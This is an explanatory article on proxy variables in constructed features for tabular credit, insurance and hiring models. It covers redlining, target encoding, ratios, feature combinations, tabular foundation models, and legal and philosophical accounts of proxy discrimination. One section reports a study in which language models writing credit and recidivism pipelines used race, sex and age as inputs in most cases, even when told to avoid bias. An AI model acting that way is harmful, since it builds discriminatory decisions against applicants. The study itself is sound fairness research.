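# Proxy variables and fairness in feature construction for tabular models

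## What constructed features and proxies are

Lenders, insurers, employers and public agencies fit statistical models to tables of data about people. The models help to decide who gets a loan, an interview or a grant, or what an insurance policy costs. Each column that goes into such a model is a *feature*. Some features, such as income, come straight from a form. People build others, called *constructed features* (or engineered features), from raw data. Examples are the ratio of someone's debts to their income and the past default rate of a postcode.

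Law and ordinary morality restrict decisions based on race, sex, age and similar characteristics, so organisations often leave them out of the table. Other columns may still contain the same information, and a constructed feature may contain it in a form that a model can use more easily. A column that stands in for a protected characteristic is a *proxy*.

### One loan application

A *tabular model* is trained on a table of data, usually with one row per person or case. For example, a lender might have records of 50,000 past loans. Each row gives one borrower's monthly income, monthly debt payments, years of credit history, occupation and postcode on the day of the application. Another column records whether the borrower later defaulted (stopped repaying). That column is the *target*, the outcome the lender wants to predict. During *training*, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers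 so that its predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as it can get them.

A new applicant earns 3,000 a month and pays 900 of it towards existing debts. The model turns her row into a *score*, say a 7% chance of default, and the lender compares the score with a *cutoff*. The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that the right cutoff depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If the lender earns 1 on every repaid loan and loses 9 on every default, it breaks even at a 10% chance of default, because 0.9 × 1 equals 0.1 × 9. With a cutoff of 10%, the lender approves this applicant and rejects one with a score of 12%.

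The 7% is based on other people's outcomes. The chapter describes the ideal score as a lookup table that gives, for each combination of feature values, the share of people with those values who had the outcome. Every column therefore helps determine whom the applicant is compared with, and adding or changing a column changes the comparison.

### Why people construct features

Constructed features help because data are limited and each type of model misses certain patterns, even though a flexible model could in theory work out any useful combination of columns for itself (Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026, *TabPrep*). A decision tree, for example, splits the data on one column at a time, such as income above 2,500 or debt payments above 800. Whether a borrower is overstretched depends on the two columns together, which the tree can only approximate with many small splits, each leaving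 less data for the next. If the tree is given the ratio of debt payments to income, 0.30 for the applicant above, it needs only one split. Tschalzev and colleagues found that tree-based models did badly on datasets with known arithmetic patterns like this one, and that even neural networks improved when given the computed features.

The common kinds of constructed feature are these:

- A ratio divides one column by another, as debt-to-income does.
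- A numeric transform rescales a column, for instance by taking the logarithm of income so that very large incomes count for less.
- Binning cuts a number into ranges, so that 23 and 27 both become "20 to 29".
- One-hot encoding gives every category, such as every occupation, its own column of zeros and ones.
- Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, by the average past outcome of the people in it.
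- A category combination treats each pair of values, such as nurse plus a particular region, as a category of its own.
- A group average attaches to each person a summary of their group, such as the mean income of their postcode.
- A relative feature compares the person with the group, for instance income minus the postcode's mean income.
- A distance measures how far apart two things are, such as the applicant's home and the nearest branch.

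In *How Usable is Automated Feature Engineering for Tabular Data?*, Schäfer, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 53 methods for automating feature engineering and found them generally hard to use. People who know the field therefore still do much of this work.

The case for constructing features has weakened for *tabular foundation models*. Developers pretrain these models on many different tables, and a user then applies one to a new table by giving it the rows as examples. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried up to 26 kinds of feature engineering on 13 small datasets, including a table of 1,000 credit applicants. With the first version of a model called TabPFN, the best transformation for a typical classification dataset added 1.21 points on an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, but with the third version it added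 0.25. The typical transformation never improved the score.

That result applies to features built from columns already in the table. A census average for the applicant's postcode adds new information, and Wu and colleagues found that extra examples from related datasets still helped the strongest models. The result also does little to ease concerns about proxies, because a model that can work out a debt ratio from two raw columns without help may also be able to make a good guess at the applicant's sex from twenty.

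### Protected attributes and proxies

A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on the basis of which law or morality restricts treating people differently. The list varies by country and field. For lending in the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 names race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, among other things. According to the *Classification* chapter, such lists contain socially salient categories that people have used in the past to justify systematic ill-treatment, so they include religion but not shoe size.

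A proxy can be one feature, such as the name on a CV as a proxy for gender, or several together, such as a person's browsing history. *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), which gives these examples, counts any feature that correlates with a protected attribute as a proxy. The US Federal Reserve's definition, as reported in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), is stricter and requires that the feature predict the target only because of its link with the group. Lawyers and philosophers have other definitions.

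The dispute matters because, on the broad definition, nearly every useful column in a lending table is a proxy to some degree. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, but Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, notes that practitioners accept them anyway. Length of credit history gives some information about age, since a 25-year-old can't have a 30-year history. The degree to which a feature is a proxy is called its *proxy capacity*, meaning how well someone could recover the protected attribute from it.

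A protected attribute can also be a proxy for something a lender may legitimately care about. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, imagine a bank that would like to know whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss, but cannot observe this. If such help is more common in some ethnic groups than in others, the bank may be tempted to use ethnicity as a stand-in, which would make its predictions more accurate but would still be illegal. Both kinds of proxy can occur in one model, with postcode standing in for ethnicity and ethnicity standing in for family support.

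### Redlining

The best-known proxy in lending is the neighbourhood. In the 1960s the sociologist John McKnight coined the word *redlining* for the way Chicago banks avoided lending in whole areas because of their residents' race. The practice was older than the word. In 1935 a federal board asked the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a US government agency, to map 239 cities by the safety of property investment, and the agency outlined the areas it rated riskiest in red. Historians still argue about how much lenders relied on these maps. The role of the Federal Housing Administration is less disputed. It insured mortgages, and it used its manuals to steer banks away from areas with "inharmonious racial groups". Between 1945 and 1959, African Americans received less than 2% of federally insured home loans.

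About 85% of the people living in the red areas of the 1935 maps were white, but those areas also contained most of the country's urban African-American households. A refusal to lend there therefore affected most Black city-dwellers, along with a larger number of white ones. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), an early computer-science paper on discrimination by algorithm, makes the general point that a group can be disproportionately affected without being a majority of the people cut off, as long as its share among them exceeds its share of the population.

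Congress outlawed redlining in housing with the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974. Two legal categories of discrimination are relevant here. *Direct discrimination*, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. *Indirect discrimination*, or disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage.

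The Princeton Review, a US tutoring company, illustrates how indirect discrimination can arise. It sold the same online service for between 6,600 and 8,400 dollars, depending on the customer's area. Journalists found that customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to get a higher price, regardless of income, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) recounts in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*. The company probably did not intend to charge Asian customers more. Proxies blur the line between direct and indirect discrimination because, as Sharma notes, a lawyer can argue that a model trained on ZIP codes or surnames also discriminates directly.

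### Why deleting the column is not enough

The obvious first step for a lender that is not allowed to use race is to delete the race column. Computer scientists call this *fairness through unawareness*, or fairness through blindness, and usually describe it as an approach that fails.

*Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) is an early formal treatment of the failure, based on rules extracted from records of past decisions. A longer paper, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini), illustrates the argument with invented figures for New York. In the example, 25% of people across the city are in the bad credit class, compared with 95% in ZIP code 10451. The dataset has no race column, so the rule linking 10451 to bad credit looks neutral. But census data show that 80% of the people in 10451 are Black. Out of every 100 residents,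 5 are not in the bad class. Even if all 5 are Black, the other 75 of the 80 Black residents are in it, which is 94%. So one can prove that Black residents of 10451 are in the bad class at least 3.7 times as often as New Yorkers in general, even though neither table contains both race and credit.

The same thing happens inside a trained model. Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, and look only at applicants with the same income and debts. In the lender's past records, 12% of those in A defaulted and 4% of those in B. A model with the group column scores them at 12% and 4%. Delete the column, and if nothing else in the table is related to group, everyone scores 8%. But suppose the table also records whether the applicant shops at a certain chain, that 90% of those who do are in A, and that 90% of those who don't are in B. Shopping there has no bearing on repayment beyond that. For a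 row with features *x*, the best available prediction is an average over the groups, weighted by how likely each group is given *x*:

P(default | *x*) = P(A | *x*) × P(default | *x*, A) + P(B | *x*) × P(default | *x*, B)

For shoppers this gives 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 4% = 11.2%, and for everyone else 4.8%. With the cutoff at 10%, the lender refuses 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The training algorithm was not given group membership. It gives weight to the shopping column because it does so for any column that makes the predictions fit past data better, whatever the reason.

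Many weak proxies can together reveal a person's group, even when no single feature is a strong proxy. The *Classification* chapter uses the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. That column alone reveals almost nothing about an individual. In an idealised case, suppose each feature follows a bell curve in both groups, the two averages are only a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and the features are independent of each other. The best guess at someone's group is then right 54% of the time with one feature, 84% with 100 features and nearly 98% with 400. Accuracy rises more slowly with real columns because the information in them overlaps.

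The standard term for this is *redundant encoding*, which means that the protected attribute is still in the data, spread over other columns. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives it as the reason unawareness is ineffective. *Fairness Through Awareness* adds that the encoding can do harm even if nobody has noticed it. It cites a 2009 study that predicted whether a man on Facebook was gay from the sexual orientation of his friends, so deleting his own stated orientation would have hidden little.

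The effect of deleting the protected attribute varies considerably between datasets. Kamiran and Calders trained decision trees on four datasets, with and without the attribute, and measured the gap between the two groups in the share of people who got the favourable prediction.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Gap with the attribute (percentage points) | Gap without it (percentage points) |
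|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | good or bad credit risk | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| US census income | income above $50,000 | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and crimes | high or low violent crime | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census 2001 | high-level or low-level occupation | 34.91 | 17.92 |

Deleting the sensitive column did almost nothing in three of the four datasets, and in the US census data the gap even grew slightly. In the Dutch data, deletion halved the gap between men and women to 18 points. Kamiran and Calders call the remaining gap the redlining effect, but in the US census data some gap would remain even if the tree never used any column as a stand-in for sex. That table includes weekly working hours and occupation, which affect income in their own right and also differ between men and women. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that a test using only predictions, outcomes and group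 membership cannot always tell a fair mechanism from an unfair one, because different mechanisms can produce identical statistics.

A more direct check is to try to predict the protected attribute from the remaining columns. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, did this with Taiwanese credit default data and got an AUC of 0.65 for gender. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their figure is modest and far from what a full copy of the gender column would give, though they take it as proof that standard fairness audits are insufficient. Two of the strongest proxies they name, marital status and age, are themselves protected attributes under US credit law, so a US lender would have had reason to scrutinize those columns anyway.

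Deleting the protected attribute can still help. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, argue that critics have been too hard on this approach. A cutoff can turn a small difference between groups into a large one. In the example with groups A and B, default rates differ by 8 points, but a model with the group column scores everyone in A at 12% and everyone in B at 4%, so a cutoff between those scores produces a refusal gap of 100 points. With only the shopping column, the gap is 80 points. Höltgen and Oliver show that logistic regression, a simple model that lenders and public agencies use widely, is especially prone to widening gaps in this way because it adds the same fixed amount to the underlying score of every member of a group. On several datasets, they found that models without the protected attribute were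 almost as accurate as models with it and treated the groups more equally. They also re-examined a real logistic regression that had used protected attributes to assign unemployed people in a European country to job training. A version without those attributes performed equally well and had smaller gaps.

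## How constructing a feature can encode a protected attribute

A feature calculated from other columns cannot contain more information about someone's race or sex than those columns contain together, but it can change what information a model can use. If a lender keeps home addresses out of its table but adds the distance from each home to the nearest branch, the model gets some of the information in the address. A feature can also take information that is already in the table, but scattered over several columns or thousands of postcodes, and condense it into one number that a simple model can use.

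### A lender with two areas

Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, 2,000 in group A and 8,000 in group B, but doesn't record which group each applicant belongs to. The applicants live in two areas, with most of group A in North and most of group B in South.

This example has two versions. In Case 1, 20% of group A and 10% of group B default, wherever they live, perhaps because fewer people in group A have relatives who can help after a job loss. In Case 2, 14% of people in North and 8% of people in South default, whatever their group.

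| Area | Group A | Group B | Group A's share of the area | Default rate in Case 1 | Default rate in Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,600 | 2,400 | 40% | 14% | 14% |
| South | 400 | 5,600 | 6.7% | 10.7% | 8% |

The postcode is a proxy in both cases because an applicant from North is six times as likely to be in group A as one from South.

### Area averages and target encoding

Some area averages reveal more about protected attributes than others. The share of a postcode's residents born abroad is close to a direct measure of national origin. Mean income is a proxy only to the extent that incomes differ between the places where different groups live.

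Census averages make it much easier for a model to use a postcode. A lender with 50,000 past loans spread over 10,000 postcodes has an average of five loans per postcode, too few to learn much about any one of them. If the lender adds to each loan a census average for its postcode, the model can learn from all 50,000 loans how that average relates to default.

Target encoding replaces each postcode with its past default rate. In Case 1 every applicant from North gets 14% and every applicant from South 10.7%. In Case 2 the values are 14% and 8%. The 14% in Case 1 is a weighted average, 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10%, of the default rates for groups A and B in North, and it matches neither group's rate. The encoded values in Case 1 differ between the areas only because group A makes up a larger share of North. In Case 2, 14% is the actual risk of each person who lives in North.

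A lender that sees only the encoded column cannot tell which case it is in. If it decides from that column alone, any cutoff between the two values refuses everyone in North in both cases, or 80% of group A and 30% of group B.

Small postcodes cause a separate problem. If 12% of borrowers default overall, the default rate among ten of them will typically miss the true rate by about 10 percentage points, and among a thousand by about 1 point. The standard remedy is *smoothing*, which pulls the encoded value towards the overall average. Mougan, Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Implications of Encoding Protected Categorical Attributes*, give the usual formula:

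encoded value = *w* × (default rate in the postcode) + (1 − *w*) × (default rate overall), with *w* = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

*n* is the number of past borrowers in the postcode and *m* is a constant the developer picks. With *m* = 100 and an overall rate of 12%, a postcode where three of ten borrowers defaulted gets a rate of 13.6% instead of 30%. The rates for North and South barely change because each has thousands of borrowers.

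Smoothing protects people in small postcodes from the bad luck of a few neighbours, but it does little to hide group membership. Even if the lender in Case 1 sets *m* to 4,000, North gets 13% and South 11.2%. The two numbers are closer together, but a decision tree can split between them as easily as before.

Mougan and colleagues found this pattern in practice. They used a table of US criminal defendants to predict whether a risk tool called COMPAS had rated each one as low risk. Some of their models had no ethnicity column, some had it in one-hot form, and others had it in target-encoded form, with varying amounts of smoothing or random noise. Including ethnicity made predictions more accurate but widened the gaps between ethnic groups, in some runs about tenfold. Without smoothing or noise, target encoding performed much like one-hot encoding. With the most smoothing or noise, it often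 performed like leaving ethnicity out. Moderate noise removed most of the extra gap from a logistic regression and reduced its accuracy slightly. Smoothing had almost no effect on tree-based models, for the reason just given.

They encoded the protected attribute itself, which lenders in most countries are not allowed to do. The same mechanism applies to postcodes, but the size of the effect depends on how segregated the postcodes are.

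### School default rates in student lending

Earnest Operations, a US company that makes and refinances student loans, used a feature that closely resembles target encoding. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement document, its refinancing model was a scorecard whose inputs and weights staff had chosen by hand. Until September 2017, one input was the *Cohort Default Rate*, the average rate at which a college's former students default on loans, which the US Department of Education publishes for each college. The model therefore represented the applicant's college as a number, as target encoding does with a postcode, but the number came from government statistics rather than Earnest's own records. It fed into a score that helped decide who got a loan and at what interest rate.

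The office alleged that this input made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be denied loans or given worse terms. It did not allege that the model had a race column. The document gives no figure for the difference. The office also alleged that Earnest never tested its models or their individual inputs for disparate impact, so the company may not have had a figure either.

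Earnest also allegedly required staff who turned down an applicant by hand to pick the reason from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu allegedly left out education variables such as the default rate, so that some applicants received wrong reasons. The company allegedly designed its later model for new student loans at least partly to reproduce decisions on refinancing. A model trained that way can pick up the effect of an old feature from the decisions it imitates, even without being given the feature.

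Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $2.5 million (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025) and to keep both the Cohort Default Rate and a school-rank variable out of all its current and future models. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court ruled on whether the feature was unlawful.

### Ratios

A ratio can differ between groups even when one of its inputs does not. If everyone owes £300 a month, but members of group A earn £2,000 a month and members of group B earn £2,500, debt-to-income is 15% for group A and 12% for group B.

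If income is already in the table, the debt-to-income ratio adds no information about group. If the lender has deliberately left income out, the ratio brings it back, because dividing the debt by the ratio gives the income (£300 / 0.15 = £2,000). People who remove a column because it is a proxy therefore need to check which features they built from it.

Ratios can also cancel a difference between groups. If members of group A owe £240 instead of £300, both groups have a debt-to-income ratio of 12%, although each raw column separates them perfectly. The link to group membership disappears if the lender replaces both columns with the ratio, but remains if it also keeps income. Real incomes and debts vary within groups, so a ratio usually weakens or strengthens the link without erasing it or making it perfect.

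### Distances, durations, bins and missing values

A distance calculated from an address can reveal which area someone lives in. If the lender's only branch is in South, everyone in South lives within 4 km of it, and everyone in North lives more than 6 km away, a split at 5 km separates the two areas exactly. The distance between two people's homes can also be a proxy. In the Netherlands, officials chose students for grant checks partly by how far they lived from their parents, and this distance turned out to be related to migration background.

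Durations can reveal sex or national origin as well as age. Years of unbroken employment will be lower for women where mothers take most career breaks, and years at a domestic address will be low for recent immigrants.

Binning discards detail, so it often weakens a proxy, but it can also expose a link that a simple model would otherwise miss. Suppose everyone in group A works 30 hours a week, while half of group B works 20 hours and the other half works 40. The average is 30 in both groups. A logistic regression with a single weight for hours can only raise or lower its prediction steadily as hours increase, so it cannot single out group A. Adding a column for "25 to 35 hours" gives the model a feature that is true for everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Replacing hours with the bins "under 50 hours" and "50 or more" would instead remove the link, because everyone falls in the first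 bin.

A *missing-value flag* is a column that marks whether some other value is blank. Developers add it because blanks are often informative, but they can also reveal group membership. If 10% of the 2,000 applicants in group A and 2% of the 8,000 in group B have no credit file, the flag marks 200 people from A and 160 from B. Group A is then 20% of applicants but 56% of those flagged. A blank for spouse's income may mean that the applicant is unmarried, and marital status is a protected attribute in US lending. Leaving out the flag doesn't always help, because some tree-based programs send blanks down their own branch. If the developer fills the gaps with the average value instead, the link between blanks and group mostly disappears from that column, but people without a credit file are then scored as though they had a typical one.

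### Combinations

Two features can together reveal a protected attribute even when neither reveals anything about it alone. Suppose a lender asks two yes/no questions. Half of each group answers yes to each question, but the two answers agree for 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

| | Answers agree | Answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,800 | 200 |
| Group B | 800 | 7,200 |
| Group A's share | 69% | 2.7% |

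Two answers can each be unrelated to group even when whether they agree is related to it. Checking each column separately would miss this link, so tests for proxies must also cover sets of features. A logistic regression on the two answers cannot use the link either, but it can if a constructed feature records whether the answers agree.

Whether a model would then use the feature depends on the target. In Case 1, group A defaults more often. If the answers have no link with default except through group membership, the default rate is 16.9% among applicants whose answers agree and 10.3% among the rest. A developer who keeps any feature that improves predictions will keep this one. In Case 2, the feature is just as good a proxy, but it doesn't improve predictions once the table includes the postcode, because everyone in an area has the same risk.

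Mougan and colleagues also joined ethnicity and marital status into a single attribute with 46 values, such as "African-American, single". The largest gap between groups in the share of people with a high-risk rating whom the model correctly identified was 0.015 for ethnicity, 0.08 for marital status and 0.16 for the joined attribute. These figures come from models that did not include the attributes at all, so they can't show what adding a combined feature does, though the paper presents them as evidence that building combined features worsens discrimination. The same kind of model looks worse when its results are compared across dozens of small groups instead of a few large ones, partly because of real disadvantage and partly because of noise. Better evidence is that adding the joined attribute, one-hot or target-encoded, widened the gap beyond 0.16, and that smoothing or added noise brought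 it back down.

### Features that weaken the link

Replacing a proxy with the quantity it stands in for can reveal less about a protected attribute. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 drivers in each of four postcodes. Group A makes up 60% of the drivers in two of them and 10% in the other two. One postcode of each kind has 8 car thefts a year per 1,000 cars, and the other has 3. A driver's postcode gives a lot of information about their group, but the measured theft rate gives none, because group A makes up 35% of drivers in both the high-theft and the low-theft postcodes.

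Replacing the postcode with its theft rate weakens the proxy by grouping together postcodes with different populations. If both high-theft postcodes were the ones with many group A drivers, the theft rate would be as strong a proxy as the postcode. With only two areas, like North and South, any measured rate that differs between them identifies the area exactly. Using a measured rate also makes it harder for the model to use differences between postcodes that are unrelated to theft.

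*Automated Feature Engineering for Algorithmic Fairness* (Salazar, Neutatz and Abedjan, 2021) describes FairExp, a tool that looks for such features automatically. The user marks the protected attribute and the *inadmissible* columns, those through which the protected attribute should not influence the decision, such as a ZIP code. The program then builds features by repeatedly applying operations such as adding, multiplying, taking logarithms and averaging within categories. From the 21 columns of a German credit table, it builds about 1,000 features at the second-lowest level of complexity, 1,800 at the next and 7,500 at the one after that, far more than a person could review.

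FairExp works through candidate features from simple to complex and keeps each one that improves accuracy. In a second pass, it drops features if that improves a fairness measure. The measure compares the odds of a favourable decision between groups, among people who are alike on the admissible columns. FairExp then offers the user a range of feature sets with different trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. An ordinary automated search has only the first pass, so it keeps a proxy that improves accuracy.

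Salazar and colleagues give an example of a fair feature made from an unfair one, using US census data in which marital status is closely related to sex. Their new feature is how much people of each marital status vary in whether they work for local government. It averages 0.24 for both women and men among people earning up to $50,000, and 0.25 for both among higher earners.

Equal averages for men and women are weak evidence that the feature doesn't encode sex. The feature has one value per marital status, so if those values all differ, a decision tree can recover the status and then make a good guess at sex. In the working hours example above, a bin likewise separated the groups even though their averages were equal. FairExp can also run a statistical check for this kind of dependence, which is a better safeguard than comparing averages.

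### Language models that write features

Developers increasingly ask large language models to propose features. In *LLM-FE* (2025), for instance, the model gets a description of the task and the columns, and an evolutionary search improves on its proposals. Because a language model draws on knowledge from outside the dataset, it may suggest a debt ratio, or a feature that tracks race, without any evidence from the data that the feature helps.

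It is unclear how often this happens. *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features For Tabular Data* (2024) found that two language models mostly chose simple operations, such as adding two columns, and that their features made predictions worse on average. Simple features are at least easy for a person to check. Language models have improved a lot since, so their features may now be more useful but harder to review.

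If the developer then keeps features according to accuracy, the selection step can favour proxies, whatever the language model's features were meant to capture. *Memory-Augmented LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Automated Feature Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), which describes a team of language-model agents called MALMAS, identifies this as a risk of its own method and recommends that users mark protected attributes explicitly and audit the results for fairness. More generally, Lin and Booth (2026) write in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that automatically choosing a few columns out of many can widen gaps between groups if the chosen columns are informative about group membership.

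*From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (Bui, Heilmann and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of language models in this area, and it concerns raw columns. It asked ten models to write code that trains a predictor on one of seven tables, covering subjects such as credit, insurance and recidivism. The prompt listed the available columns and let the model choose which to use. The models included sensitive columns such as race, sex and age as inputs in about 88% of cases. They were selective. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, used 89% of the sensitive columns but only 11% of deliberately useless ones such as favourite colour. Telling the models to avoid bias had little effect, although they could usually recognise a sensitive input when shown finished code.

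The newest model in that test was GPT-5 Mini, from 2025, and current models may do better. Bui and colleagues checked whether a column was used, but did not run the code to see whether decisions became less equal. They also leave open how language models handle proxies, though two of their tables treat a place (city or region) as sensitive. A coding assistant that leaves a race column in a credit model seems unlikely to object to a target-encoded postcode, but the experiment did not test this.

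### Inside tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models can work out combinations of columns themselves. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) measured how well such models can recover a protected attribute. TabPFN predicted the attribute from the other columns of eight datasets, with accuracy between 64% and 91% depending on the dataset. These figures can mislead, because always guessing the larger group would already be right 80% of the time for the lender above.

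*Correlation removal*, a method meant to break this link, can instead reveal the protected attribute. It shifts each column so that it no longer has a linear relationship with the attribute. Suppose members of group A work 35.5 hours on average and members of group B 37. The method adds 1.2 hours to everyone in A and subtracts 0.3 from everyone in B, so both groups now average 36.7. Because people report whole hours, every adjusted value in group A now ends in .2 and every one in group B in .7, so the decimals reveal the group. In the same study, TabPFN recovered the protected attribute with 100% accuracy on all eight datasets after correlation removal, and on an income dataset the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions nearly doubled. When the researchers adjusted only the example rows and not the new applicants' rows, TabPFN's accuracy at recovering the attribute on the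 income dataset fell to 54%.

In a follow-up, *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) examined the internal numbers that a small version of TabPFN computes for each person. A second model could predict sex, race or age with an average AUC of 0.783 from the raw columns and 0.746 from the internal numbers. The internal numbers therefore kept most of the columns' information about group, even though the small TabPFN had not received the attribute as an input for the people it was scoring. When the researchers trained a model to suppress that information, the AUC from the internal numbers fell to 0.542, close to guessing. They also compared full-size models on 120 prediction tasks from US census surveys, and the two most accurate, TabPFN 2.5 and TabICLv2, had the largest gaps between groups.

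Developers pretrain TabPFN on artificial tables generated from simulated causes and effects, which might train it to ignore columns that are merely correlated with the target. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested this by adding a fake column that followed the target in the training data and had the opposite relationship to it in the test data. On heart-disease data, 87% of TabPFN's predictions stayed the same when the column flipped, compared with 51% for logistic regression. On law-school data, only 27% of its predictions stayed the same, compared with 62% for a random forest, an older method that averages many decision trees.

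They also removed 70% of the people in certain groups from the training data, such as women with long working hours in a census income table. Unlike blank cells, these missing rows can't be marked with a flag. On the income data, the gap between groups in the rate of favourable predictions grew from 16 to 23 percentage points for TabPFN and from 12 to 16 for the random forest.

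## Which uses of a proxy are wrongful

Almost every feature reveals something about a protected attribute, so banning all correlated columns would rule out nearly every tabular model. The strength of a correlation also depends on the population. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, imagines a hiring tool sold worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta. One of its features has no correlation with the protected attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. An auditor who tries enough populations can make almost any feature look like a proxy.

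Someone therefore has to decide which links between a feature and a protected attribute make the feature a proxy. US law demands a much stronger justification for treating people differently because of a protected attribute than for using a neutral rule that happens to hurt a group. Hellman (2023), in *Defining Disparate Treatment*, argues that the choice between these two categories is the key step in such disputes. If a postcode counts as a proxy for race, a lender may need the stronger justification to use it. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson calls the question of what makes a feature a proxy the *hard proxy problem*. The practical problem is how to keep a model from relying on a new proxy each time someone removes the old one.

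### Three test cases

The law professor Deborah Hellman returned to the question two years later. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, sorts the existing answers into statistical, historical and intentional accounts and tries them on hypothetical cases, including these:

- **Support group:** A life insurer may not use genetic information. Its pricing model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a particular genetic disease.
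- **Unintentional redlining:** A bank's model has never had access to anyone's race. It uses zip codes to predict repayment and turns down a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers.
- **First-generation students:** A college may not consider race. It favours applicants who would be the first in their family to graduate, because it wants to admit more Black and Latino students.

Computer scientists have added a causal account, which asks what the model does with the feature.

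| Account | A feature is a proxy if | Support group | Redlining | First-generation students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | it is useful only because of its link to the protected attribute | Yes | No | Yes |
| Historical | past discrimination explains whom it picks out | No | Yes | Probably |
| Intentional | the decision-maker chose it because of its link to the attribute | No | No | Disputed |
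| Causal | it is associated with the attribute and affects the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For the first three accounts, the verdicts on the support group and redlining are Hellman's. The others follow from the definitions.

### Features that predict only through the group

Prince and Schwarcz (2020) give the statistical account in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They set two conditions for proxy discrimination. A neutral practice must disproportionately harm members of a protected class, and its usefulness to whoever adopts it must come, "at least in part", from that disproportionate harm. To test the second condition, one adds the protected attribute to the model and checks whether the feature still predicts the target.

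In their version, the support group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Group membership would probably stop predicting insurance claims once a model included each applicant's genetic risk, so membership is a proxy for genetic risk. It would probably not be a proxy for race, even if the higher premiums fell mostly on African Americans, because it would predict claims just as well in a model that included race. The insurer need not intend any of this or know that its model uses group membership.

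In the example of the lender with two areas, the test classifies a target-encoded postcode differently in the two cases. In Case 1, 20% of group A and 10% of group B default in either area, so the area's default rate predicts nothing once the group is known, and the encoded postcode is a proxy. In Case 2, the encoded postcode separates people with a 14% default rate from people with an 8% rate as well within each group as it does overall, so it is not a proxy. Yet a lender that refuses everyone in North turns down the same people in both cases, so on this account equally unequal decisions can differ in whether they involve a proxy.

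The test can also show that group membership is itself the proxy. In Case 2, 12.8% of group A and 9.8% of group B default, but only because a larger share of group A lives in North. Anyone who used group membership to predict default in this case would be using it as a proxy for area.

Prince and Schwarcz's account also suggests a remedy for Case 1. They argue that a model will almost inevitably find proxies when the law bars it from using a trait that holds predictive information other data can't capture more directly. If group A defaults more often only because fewer of its members have relatives who can help after a job loss, a lender that could measure family support would no longer need the postcode. Group A would still get more refusals, but each refusal would depend on the applicant's own circumstances.

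Real data usually fall between the two cases. Suppose every default rate is halfway between its values in Case 1 and Case 2. North's rate is then 14% and South's 9.3%, a gap of 4.7 percentage points. Within each group the gap between the areas is 3 points, so just over a third of the postcode's predictive power comes from its link with group. This postcode is a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's phrase "at least in part", but not under Hellman's reading of them, which requires that a proxy's predictive power come *only* from that link.

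The same difference matters for unintentional redlining, Hellman's counterexample. Zip codes correlate with wealth and income as well as race, so they would still predict repayment in a model that included race. On the strict reading they are not proxies, although many people would say they are. The looser wording can count them as proxies, but it then covers any feature that gets even a little of its accuracy from race, which in lending could be most features.

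Sharma objects to tests of this type because they depend on the target. The same feature can be a proxy in a model of loan defaults but not in a model of car theft, however much it reveals about race. This dependence is inconvenient for a company that wants one list of suspect features for all its models. It is less of a problem for someone judging a particular decision, because the complaint is usually about how a feature was used, such as a lender's use of a postcode.

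### Features with a discriminatory past

On the historical account, the reason a feature correlates with a protected attribute matters more than the statistical form of the correlation. In one version, which Hellman proposed and criticised in the same 2023 article, a feature is a proxy if it correlates with the protected attribute and a history of discrimination or injustice explains the correlation. Zip codes easily meet this definition because discrimination helped to determine who lives where.

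Johnson's version does not require a correlation with the protected class. She holds that a feature is a proxy when it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against that class. For example, a lender might still avoid a district that banks marked as risky decades ago because Black people lived there. On her view, this could count as proxy use even if the district's population has since changed completely.

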